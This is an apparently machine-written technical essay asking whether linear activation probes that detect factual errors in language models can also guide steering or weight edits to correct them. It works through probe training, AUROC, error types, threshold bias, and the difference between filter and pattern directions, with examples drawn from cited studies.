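# Whether activation probing enables editing of factual errors in language models

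## Probes, edits and the kinds of factual error

Activation probing reads information out of a neural network while the network runs. A researcher records the numbers, called activations, that a language model computes as it processes text, trains a small separate classifier on them, and checks how well the classifier recovers some property, such as whether a sentence is true or in which year a person was born. Model editing changes what a trained model outputs about a chosen fact without retraining the model from scratch. Probes can detect many wrong answers from a model's internal state. Whether they also help to fix those answers depends a good deal on the kind of error and on what counts as a fix.

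### From a question to an answer

To answer the question "In which year was Ada Lovelace born?" (the answer is 1815), a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network (or MLP), which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position.

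*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts an earlier account of how a fact travels along this route. In the early layers, the positions of the name ("Ada Lovelace") accumulate attributes of the person. In the middle layers, attention carries that information to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the requested attribute.

The last step is simple enough to write down, as Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, do. The model normalizes the final activation h at the last position and takes its dot product with a fixed vector u_v for every token v in the vocabulary. The result is that token's logit:

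z_v = h · u_v

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose each year is a single token and only two years are possible. If 1815, the right answer, has a logit of 9 and 1816 has a logit of 10, their probabilities are about 27% and 73%. A model that always takes the most likely token then outputs 1816, even though the activation gave considerable support to 1815. Ruscio and Thompson define the selection margin as the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other answers. Here it is −1.

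### Reading an activation with a probe

A linear probe takes an activation h and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w holds one weight for each component of h, b is a constant, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a toy activation h = (2, −1), weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the weighted sum is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. The vector w is also a direction in the space of activations: moving h along w raises p, and moving it at right angles to w leaves p unchanged.

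The direction usually comes from either logistic regression or a difference of means. Logistic regression searches for the w and b that make the labels of the examples most probable, by minimizing the average loss, which is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. The difference of means needs no search, because w is just the mean activation of the positive class minus that of the negative class, μ₁ − μ₀, and b is set so that the boundary falls midway between the two means. The two directions can differ. Suppose the first component of h contains the signal plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The class means differ only in the first component, so the difference of means is proportional to (1, 0). Logistic regression separates the classes better by subtracting the second component from the first to remove the noise, so its direction is close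 to (1, −1).

A probe's labels determine what it measures. A truth probe is trained on statements labeled true or false. A correctness probe is trained on the model's own answers, labeled right or wrong, and predicts whether a given answer is right. An attribute probe estimates a specific property, such as a birth year, usually with a regression that uses the weighted sum without the sigmoid. One can then compare the estimate with a reference source.

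Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) show in *Inside-Out* how much care labeling takes. They wanted a probe that separates right from wrong answers to the same question, so they trained it mostly on questions the model could already answer. For the positive example, they used the model's own correct answer, and for the negative, they sampled further answers until they got a wrong one. They trained one probe per layer and chose the layer using separate development questions.

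The standard score for a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for wrong answers gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three right answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer (all except 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

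AUROC does not account for how rare errors are, which matters when a probe's alarms are used to trigger interventions. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the probe's threshold flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, it raises 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. Intervening on every flagged answer would then mean intervening mostly on correct answers.

### Two places to intervene

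Steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights as they are. In the most common form, the operator picks a layer and a token position and replaces the activation h there with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. The change lasts only for that run, so the operator must apply the vector again to steer the next one. Within a single answer, the operator can add the vector at every new token or only once. Ruscio and Thompson, for instance, intervene only at the first token of the answer and let the model write the rest unaided. This still affects later tokens, because the first token stays in the text and the model conditions on it.

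A weight edit changes the model's parameters from W to W + Δ, aiming to alter what the model outputs about a chosen fact. The change is saved with the model and affects every later prompt until someone restores the old weights. The best-known methods are ROME and MEMIT. ROME makes a rank-one change to a single weight matrix. A probe could in principle help with steering by supplying the direction v, or with weight editing by indicating which layer to change.

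### Three kinds of factual error

A language model can give a wrong birth year for three different internal reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases.

The first is unexpressed knowledge: the right answer can be read from the activations, but the model outputs a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues report a case from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name, and the model put a probability of 0.76 on "BMW". The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. Yet the probe ranked it first, with 0.465 against 0.024 for "BMW". (Note that 0.465 is below one half. Used as a plain yes-or-no classifier, the same probe would have rejected every candidate, including the right one; the knowledge shows only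 in the ranking.)

When a model encodes a fact but fails to recall it, correcting the error requires no new information. The correction has to make the right answer more likely in the output whenever the fact comes up. Sometimes this is possible without changing the model's internals. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that letting models produce intermediate reasoning before answering recovers 40–65% of the facts that they encode but cannot recall directly. Interventions on activations therefore have to be judged against this alternative.

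In a stored error, the model has learned the wrong fact and represents it the same way it represents correct ones. Suppose a widely copied web page gives Lovelace's birth year as 1816, and the training text repeats this mistake more often than the true year. The attribute probe then reads 1816, which matches the model's output, so the error can only be found by checking an outside source. A repair has to take the correct year from that source and replace the learned association.

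Cheang and colleagues describe a closely related error. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may continue with "Chicago" because the two names occur together so often in its training text. The computation behind this error looks much like the recall of a true fact, and the detectors they tested on a LLaMA model had an AUROC of only about 0.48–0.69 on such errors. The model may well represent Honolulu too, however, so this is not a clear case of a stored error.

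When a model has never learned a fact, it guesses. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, the model continues "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". These guesses are much easier to detect (AUROC about 0.86–0.93), but editing the activations cannot recover a birthplace the model never learned. Someone has to add it to the prompt or the weights, or else train the model to decline. When Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse, they refused on 82% of guesses of this kind but only 33% of association-driven errors like the Chicago one.

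The frequency of each kind of error depends heavily on the model and on how obscure the facts are. Of the 8,787 wrong answers that Cheang and colleagues collected from LLaMA-3-8B, 84% showed no strong reliance on the subject of the question, which suggests that most of the errors came from missing facts. That figure is probably too high, because their cutoff for "strong" was the average reliance among correct answers, and many correct answers must also fall below that average.

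Calderon and colleagues tested much larger models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the text that preceded it on Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Developers favour Wikipedia as training text, so models would surely do worse on facts from elsewhere. But for strong models and reasonably documented facts, failed recall looks like the larger problem. The test cannot count stored errors separately because it only checks whether a model can produce the right answer.

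Individual errors are harder to classify than these shares suggest. Ruscio and Thompson point out that reasonable probes give conflicting results about which facts a model has available, so they decode each answer with three different readers and compare the trained one with a control trained on random labels. A probe that ranks the right answer first is decent evidence that the model has knowledge it did not express. Failure to find the right answer is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the probe may be the wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues also note that recognizing a wrong answer does not guarantee knowledge of the right one, so detecting an error does not show whether the model knows the correct answer.

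### Correction and repair

An intervention corrects an error when it turns a particular wrong output into the right one, for example when a model that answered 1816 now answers 1815 to the same question. Some experiments don't achieve this. Ruscio and Thompson raised the right answer's support to the level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models they studied, this made the right first token the top-ranked one for the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. They also had to know the right answer to choose the direction.

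Repair also requires the model to get the fact and its consequences right across different wordings, without damage to other facts. After a repair, the model should answer 1815 when the question about Lovelace's birth year is reworded, and should name Lovelace when asked which daughter of Lord Byron was born that year. It should also give her age at her death in November 1852 as 36. Its answer for Byron's own birth year should not change.

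Calderon and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if it answers each of four questions about it correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts. There are two differently worded questions in each direction. This criterion covers rewordings and reversals, but not consequences of the fact, such as a person's age at death.

Side damage is the share of previously right answers that an intervention makes wrong. Even a small share can outweigh the gains. If a method corrects 30 of 200 wrong answers and breaks 40 of 800 right ones, its side damage is only 5%, but the model ends up with ten fewer right answers than before.

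### The step from detection to editing

This section examines the inference that if a probe separates wrong answers from right ones at some layer, its direction w represents the error and that layer is where the error is located. On this reasoning, moving activations along w, or changing the weights at that layer, should correct the answer.

Probing began as a way to diagnose networks rather than edit them. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied image classifiers, compared their probes to thermometers and made sure that the probes never influenced the network. In one experiment, they built a needlessly deep network with a shortcut past its first half. The probes showed that the first half carried no useful signal, but they were not used to fix the problem.

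Two years later, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to edit the activations of an LSTM, an older type of language model that processes a sentence word by word. The model had to choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject when other nouns stood between them. Probes showed that in sentences where the model went on to choose the wrong verb, the subject's number was often poorly encoded from the start. So the researchers paused the model after the subject, shifted its activations slightly to bring the probe's prediction closer to the correct number, and let it continue. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences.

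The inference succeeded here, but under easy conditions. The researchers supplied the correct grammatical number for every sentence, and the property had only two values, so "not singular" already meant "plural". A birth year has hundreds of possible values. A correctness probe that flags 1816 as wrong returns a single score, which doesn't identify 1815 as the correct year.

In his review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) wrote of the hope that probing would suggest ways to improve models: "Presently, there are few such successful examples." He also stressed that a probe is trained separately from the model, so the probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the information. For this reason, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter for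 a concept, with interventions as one way to test them.

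## How probes detect errors and what their readings show

Most of the work of building a probe goes into preparing its training examples. If the true statements tend to be longer than the false ones, a probe can score well by detecting length, and its direction will then have little to do with truth. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure meant to prevent this. The paper's four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) are unrelated to factual error, but a probe for truth or for birth years requires much the same steps.

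### Building a probe

The University of Toronto researchers began with 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg. For each concept, they had GPT-4o write pairs of new passages that copy the sentence structure of an original passage, with only one passage in each pair expressing the concept. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. The researchers then had GPT-4o label every passage again using a second prompt, which they refined until GPT-4o's labels matched their own on more than 90% of at least 360 passages. They kept only the pairs whose passages received opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 passages per concept. The equivalent pair for a truth probe would be "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815" and "Ada Lovelace was born in 1816".

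A probe can read either the activation of a passage's last token, which can carry information from every earlier token through attention, or the average of all the tokens' activations. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried both at every layer of seven open models, training on 70% of the passages, tuning on 10% and testing on the rest. In Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 components, the last-token probe for ambition was right 81% of the time at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32.

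Averaging the token vectors already allowed 87% accuracy at layer 0, where the model has only looked up a vector for each word and has not yet applied attention or feed-forward computation. Most of the labels can therefore be predicted from the choice of words alone. The pairs share their sentence structure, but one member says "aim to reach" and the other "need". In longer texts, the last-token reading did depend on what the model computed from context. The researchers wrote stories of 32 sentences in which only two sentences expressed the concept. The last-token reading rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards, whereas a running average obscured the pattern.

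A probe with thousands of weights might learn the concept from its training examples instead of finding it in the activations. The researchers ran two controls for this. In the first, they trained probes on shuffled labels or on activations from random input, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This is a weak test, because a probe trained on shuffled labels should fall to chance whatever the activations contain. The second control is more informative because it used smaller probes, which have much less room to learn the task by themselves. The researchers compressed each activation to a few dozen numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which activations vary most, and trained probes on the result. In Llama-3-8B, probes with 40 weights reached 75–84% accuracy and probes with 80 weights reached 80–88%, depending on the layer. The researchers still regard the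 difference between reading a concept and learning it as a matter of degree. They also warn that accuracy may drop on text from another source, because the same generator wrote their training and test passages.

### Decoding a value and checking it

The best-known early attribute probes are from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who showed that linear probes can read times and physical locations from a model's activations.

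Comparing a probe's reading with a reference source helps distinguish kinds of error. Ada Lovelace was born in 1815. If a model gives her birth year as 1816, a reading of 1815 suggests that it has the correct date but doesn't express it, while a reading of 1816 suggests that it has stored the wrong one. If the model has learned no date, a regression probe tends to predict something like the average year in its training examples, or a year from the period that the person's name and nationality suggest.

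The comparison cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than the probe's typical error. If a probe's readings are typically off by 20 years, it can show that a model represents a Victorian as a medieval figure, but it cannot distinguish 1815 from 1816. Each property also needs its own probe. Anyone with a reliable reference can find an error without a probe by comparing the reference directly with the model's output. The probe helps by suggesting what kind of error it is, and therefore whether the model contains a correct value that could be elicited.

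When there are few possible values, a probe can identify the exact one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign one word to KEY1 (such as "apple") and another to KEY2 (such as "banana"), with filler text after each, and then ask for KEY1. There were about 50 possible words, so guessing succeeds about 2% of the time. With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered only 20% of 800 trials correctly. In 64% of its errors, it chose a wrong word from the list. On these errors, a linear probe at the final layer recovered the right word 73.9% of the time.

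The 73.9% recovery rate is the highest of four. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe recovered 39.0%. In a variant where the prompt reassigned the same key several times and asked for its first value, the two results were 35.4% and 12.4%. In the setting where the final-layer probe recovered 73.9%, a probe halfway up the network recovered 8.3%.

The prompt contained all the right words, so the experiment tests how a model uses what it has just read rather than facts stored in its weights. It does clearly show that the last activation before the output can contain the right value while the model outputs another. Karim and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't use a probe. With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the right assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. However, whoever inserts the reminder must know the right assignment.

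### Scoring statements

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained truth probes on questions paired with proposed answers and compared the probes' readings with the models' outputs on the same questions. When asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, one model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while a probe on its activations gave "yes" a 0.1 chance of being correct.

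The researchers used two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, cut to one right and one wrong answer) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowdworkers). They also tried a weighted average of the two probabilities, with the weight chosen on separate examples. Accuracy was as follows, in percent, with a dash where the average brought no gain:

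| Dataset | Model | Output | Probe | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Some earlier researchers had likened such disagreements between probe and output to lying, in which the model represents the truth but outputs something else. Liu and colleagues tested this interpretation by sorting the disagreements by confidence. It fits best when the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong. Only CREAK had many such cases, and it also had many in which the probe was wrong. On the other two datasets, the probe or the output was usually unsure when they disagreed, and the output was right nearly as often as the probe, which is also why averaging the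 two could help.

The probes' clearest advantage was calibration. When a probe gave answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them were. But the probes were trained on labeled answers, while the models answered without any examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Much of the original gap between probes and outputs may therefore come from the probes' labels, which ordinary training can also use without editing activations.

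### Scoring the model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that the success of a correctness probe depends heavily on which token it reads. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may write a long sentence that names Hartford and then describes the city. Earlier studies usually probed the last token of the response or prompt. Orgad and her colleagues probed the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford", which they located by prompting a language model.

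On trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, this raised the probe's AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 at the last token to 0.85. The best detector that used only the output took the lowest logit among the answer's tokens and scored 0.75. The gap was narrower for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the probe scored 0.83 and the output-based detector scored 0.79. On math problems, the probes scored 0.92 for Mistral and 0.95 for Llama, while the output-based detector scored 0.71 and 0.89.

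The probes did much worse on tasks they were not trained on. Orgad and colleagues tested every pairing of ten datasets, counting a probe as successful even if its scores were reliably reversed on the new task. Most pairings scored above chance by this measure, but a detector that used only the logits usually did as well. Probes beat that detector mainly when the two tasks drew on similar skills, such as answering different sets of factual questions. These findings are evidence against Marks and Tegmark's 2023 proposal that models encode truth along a direction common to all subjects. In earlier tests of transfer, including one by Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), probes lost accuracy on new datasets but generally stayed above chance. Anyone who wants to use a probe's direction to correct errors therefore has to show that it applies to those errors.

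The same study also used the probe to choose among the model's answers. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the probe scored highest, which changes nothing inside the model. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct on all three tasks they tried. Accuracy rose little on questions that the model already answered mostly correctly. Where the model was mostly wrong, alternated between two answers, or produced many different ones, gains reached 30–40 points in some groups. Orgad and her colleagues present the procedure as a diagnostic tool and do not propose it as a remedy. The probe can only pick a right answer that the model has produced at least once.

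### Right answers that the model does not produce

Gekhman and colleagues turned this observation into a definition. Take a question, a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and any method S for scoring an answer. The model's knowledge K under that method is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs with S(right) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs)

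For the Volvo B58 question, the candidates include two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight right-wrong pairs. By output probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 1. The researchers say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the average K under some internal score exceeds the average K under every score based on its outputs by a statistically significant margin.

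The researchers could not test every possible output-based score, so they compared the probe with the three most likely to match it: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. The test covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe had a higher K than all three scores in all twelve combinations of model and question type. On average its K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best alternative was always the "True" probability, so even without a probe, the models were better at checking an answer than at producing it.

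For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the reference answer never appeared in the model's samples, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once the researchers added it to the candidates. The share falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the reference answer a probability below 1% and the samples must contain no differently worded correct answer. Both percentages count only perfect rankings, so a single mistake by the automatic grader can add or remove a question.

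Using such a probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers per question raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over taking the most likely token at each step, which gave the three models an average accuracy of 21.2%. Choosing the most probable sample gave 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score gave 23.7%. With the reference answer added to the candidates, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time. That larger gain isn't achievable in practice, because someone has to supply the answer that the model fails to produce. Steering might avoid this problem if it could make such answers likely enough to appear among the samples.

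### A misplaced threshold

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation of some of these gaps. The study gave the very small model Qwen3-0.6B the premises of an argument and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on argument forms absent from the probe's training set.

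By the reasoning of the earlier studies, this model knows a great deal that it doesn't express. But the researchers also looked at its logits. With the choice restricted to two tokens, a model answers YES whenever the margin

m = z_YES − z_NO

is above zero. Suppose the margin is 4 for a typical valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one. The model then answers YES to both, although the margin ranks them correctly, and moving the threshold from 0 to 3 would separate them. Something close to this happened in the experiment. All 1,200 margins were positive, and the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887. A threshold of about 2.93, which the researchers fitted on 29 argument forms and tested on the thirtieth, in rotation, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. They got the same 81.0% without any labels by placing the threshold at the median margin, since they knew that half the conclusions were valid.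 Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect (81.4%), mostly because it lowered the margins until they were centered on zero.

In the smallest model, the probe's AUROC was still about 0.08 higher than the margin's, but the gap shrank to about 0.01 in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 4-billion model made 82 errors, and the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of them (63.4%). Replacing all the model's answers with the probe's verdicts would correct those 52 errors and raise accuracy from 93.2% to 95.0%, the probe's overall accuracy. These figures imply that it would also break about 30 of the answers that had been right, or about 2.7%.

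A shifted threshold probably explains part of the older results too. On CREAK, the outputs of both models in Liu and colleagues' study were right only about half the time, as one would expect from a model that gives nearly every claim the same verdict. The researchers used a single prompt template and expected that better ones existed.

But a constant bias in the scores cannot explain hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues measured it, because adding a constant to every answer's score leaves the order of the answers unchanged, and K depends only on that order. Their "True" probability is also closely related to the YES–NO margin, and the probe beat it for every model and type of question. The logic task has only two possible answers, so correcting a bias toward one of them can fix many errors, but adjusting a single threshold cannot make a model name Volvo instead of BMW.

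Villuri and colleagues found that a probe could still distinguish valid from invalid conclusions after they removed the premises, with an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. A probe on factual answers may likewise favor a plausible answer over the correct one.

They also had models write their own conclusions and compared probes with ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness. For the 4-billion model, the visible features predicted correctness with an AUROC of at least 0.947, while the probes reached at most 0.837. The errors were often fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. A wrong name in a one-line factual answer affects fewer of these features, so they would surely predict correctness less well there. But length and format are an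 easy baseline to compute, and a probe that fails to beat them provides no evidence about the inside of the model.

### Knowledge of the answer or difficulty of the question

A probe may also succeed because some questions are hard for every model. An answer about an obscure person is probably wrong, and one can predict this without knowing anything about the particular model. Orgad and colleagues found a strong signal immediately after the question, before the model had written any of its answer, which is where one would expect a signal of the question's difficulty to appear.

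Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus*. They gave the same questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained probes on activations at the last token of the question to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read a different model's. On three sets of factual questions, the second kind did about as well as the first for two of the three models. On math problems, they did as well for all three. In a follow-up test on factual questions, the names and nouns alone were enough to achieve a substantial part of the predictive power.

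This comparison has a flaw. On factual questions, any two of the models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe on the second model's activations could predict the first model's success just by predicting the second's. To correct for this, the researchers looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better than another model's did in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but there was still no such advantage on the math problems. The advantage for facts was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from recalling particular facts.

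The advantage of a model's own probe over an outside one was still small. In a version of the test that included a fourth, larger model, the biggest difference at any model's best layer was 0.081 in AUROC, for Gemma on TriviaQA. Working back from the figures that Ashuach and colleagues report, the model's own probe scored roughly 0.56, little better than guessing, and the outside one 0.48. These are the hardest cases, selected so that general difficulty gives no help, and the probes saw only the question. A probe on the answer tokens has more information, because it can register whether the particular answer fits what the model has learned about the subject. But for probes that read only the question, most of the apparent self-knowledge seems to be knowledge of which questions are hard.

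Gekhman and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question, which keeps the difficulty constant. Their results remain the best evidence that a probe can detect information about the right answer itself.

### Why stored errors escape

Truth and correctness probes can miss errors that the model has learned as facts, and better training examples may not fix this. Researchers label statements by whether they are true in the world, but a probe's only input is the model's activations, which depend on what the model has learned. For most statements in a training set, the label agrees with what the model has learned. "Paris is the capital of France", for example, is both true and something the model has learned. A probe can therefore get nearly every label right by detecting whether a statement matches what the model has learned.

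Suppose the only information activations carry about a statement's truth is whether it matches what the model has learned, and 95% of the matching statements in the training set are true. The best possible probe then gives every matching statement a score of about 0.95, including the 5% that are false. If the model has learned that Ada Lovelace was born in 1816, the probe gives that statement 0.95 and gives the true year, 1815, the low score of a mismatch. It separates stored errors from correctly learned facts no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Adding stored errors labeled "false" to the training set does not help, because nothing in their activations distinguishes them from true statements. Using such a probe to choose among sampled answers could even do harm, because if the model occasionally produced 1815, that answer would score lower than 1816.

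The assumption is too strict for some real cases. If the training text contained both years, the model may have learned the wrong one less firmly, and a probe could detect that uncertainty. A popular misconception may also appear in a recognizable kind of text, or near a refutation. A truth probe might then catch some stored errors by detecting doubt or context, but it would miss errors that the model had learned without either.

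The evidence so far is consistent with this account but doesn't settle it. Cheang and colleagues came closest to testing it directly. Their detectors did far worse on association-driven errors, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, than on guesses about unfamiliar people. Orgad and colleagues found a similar contrast by sampling 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and training probes to recognize the resulting patterns. Across four models, the probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84–0.90. The AUROC was only 0.59–0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

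However, both groups of hard-to-detect errors are mixtures. The Chicago error may not be a stored one, and the model occasionally gave the right answer to some of the questions with a consistent wrong answer. A cleaner experiment would train a model on false birth years for some obscure people and true ones for others, repeated equally often, and then test whether a probe trained on other facts could tell the two groups apart. If the argument above is right, the probe should fail.

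If that is right, a correctness probe mostly flags guesses, for which the model usually has no right answer to bring out, and misses most stored errors.

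## Why a direction that detects an error may not correct it

Even when a probe detects an error, pushing activations along its direction w may not correct the answer. One reason is that the direction that best separates two groups of activations usually differs from the direction in which activations shift when the concept changes.

### Filters and patterns

Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the class means. Let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much each component of the activation varies and how strongly the components vary together. Along a direction w, the class means lie w·δ apart, and the activations of each class have variance wᵀΣw. The best separating direction maximizes the squared gap relative to this variance, (w·δ)²/(wᵀΣw). Setting the gradient to zero shows that Σw must be proportional to δ. Up to a scale factor, then,

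w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Given enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ. The mean difference δ points the same way as w only in special cases, such as when all components are independent and have equal variance.

The earlier example of a noisy component and a noise-only component becomes exact with a few numbers. Let c be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let the activation have two components:

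x₁ = c + n
x₂ = n + e

Here n and e are independent, normally distributed noise with variances 1 and 0.1. The concept changes only x₁, so δ = (2, 0). Within each class, x₁ has variance 1, x₂ has variance 1.1, and their covariance is 1. The inverse of this covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, has rows (11, −10) and (−10, 10), so w = Σ⁻¹δ = (22, −20), which is proportional to (1.1, −1).

The probe's score is 1.1x₁ − x₂ = 1.1c + 0.1n − e. Subtracting x₂ cancels most of n and leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 0.33. The signal of 1.1 is 3.3 times as large, so the probe classifies correctly about 99.95% of the time. The mean-difference direction uses only x₁, where signal and noise are equally large, and classifies correctly 84% of the time.

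The direction that is worse at detecting errors is better for steering. Adding (2, 0) turns the activation of a false statement into that of a true one and raises the probe's score by 2.2. To raise the score by the same amount along w, the operator must add about (1.10, −1.00). This moves x₁ only a little over half as far as required and lowers x₂, which the concept never affects, by nearly a standard deviation. The result matches an activation in which c has flipped and n has also dropped by about 0.9. If n encodes, say, how formal the text is, the operator has changed the formality too. The operator can't detect this from the probe's score, which rises by 2.2 either way.

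Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described the same problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). They call w a filter and the direction of the concept's effect a pattern. A brain–computer interface for a paralyzed patient needs a good filter. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, and a filter can mislead them because it can put large weights on channels that contain only noise. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of all the data recovers the pattern, a = Σ_X w. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies this conversion to brain scans. In the example above, it gives (1.2, 0), along x₁ alone. With two classes, the conversion always returns the direction of the mean difference, which the operator could have computed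 without training a probe.

Probe weights and mean differences also point in different directions in real language models. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), Ming Liu sorted wrong answers to medical questions into three kinds of failure. The two directions differed clearly but classified the failures about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, versus 33.3% for guessing). Classification accuracy therefore doesn't determine which direction to steer along.

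### Directions for measuring and for intervening

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate two claims that people often combine when they say a model represents a concept linearly. The first is that a weighted sum of the activation can measure the concept, and the second is that adding a vector to the activation can change the concept without changing others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still lists these as distinct versions of the hypothesis.

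Their mathematics covers the last step of the model, which computes each word's logit as h · u. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are h·(u_queen − u_king), so the direction u_queen − u_king measures gender. An ordinary probe may also measure something else. For instance, if the French text in its training set is mostly about men, the probe can use signs of French to predict gender.

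An intervening direction for gender has to raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing, for example, the log-odds of "King" over "king". Suppose the measuring directions for gender and capitalization are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the activation changes the gender reading by 1 and the capitalization reading by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) changes the gender reading by 0.8 and the capitalization reading by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The best direction for changing gender therefore depends on which other concepts should be preserved.

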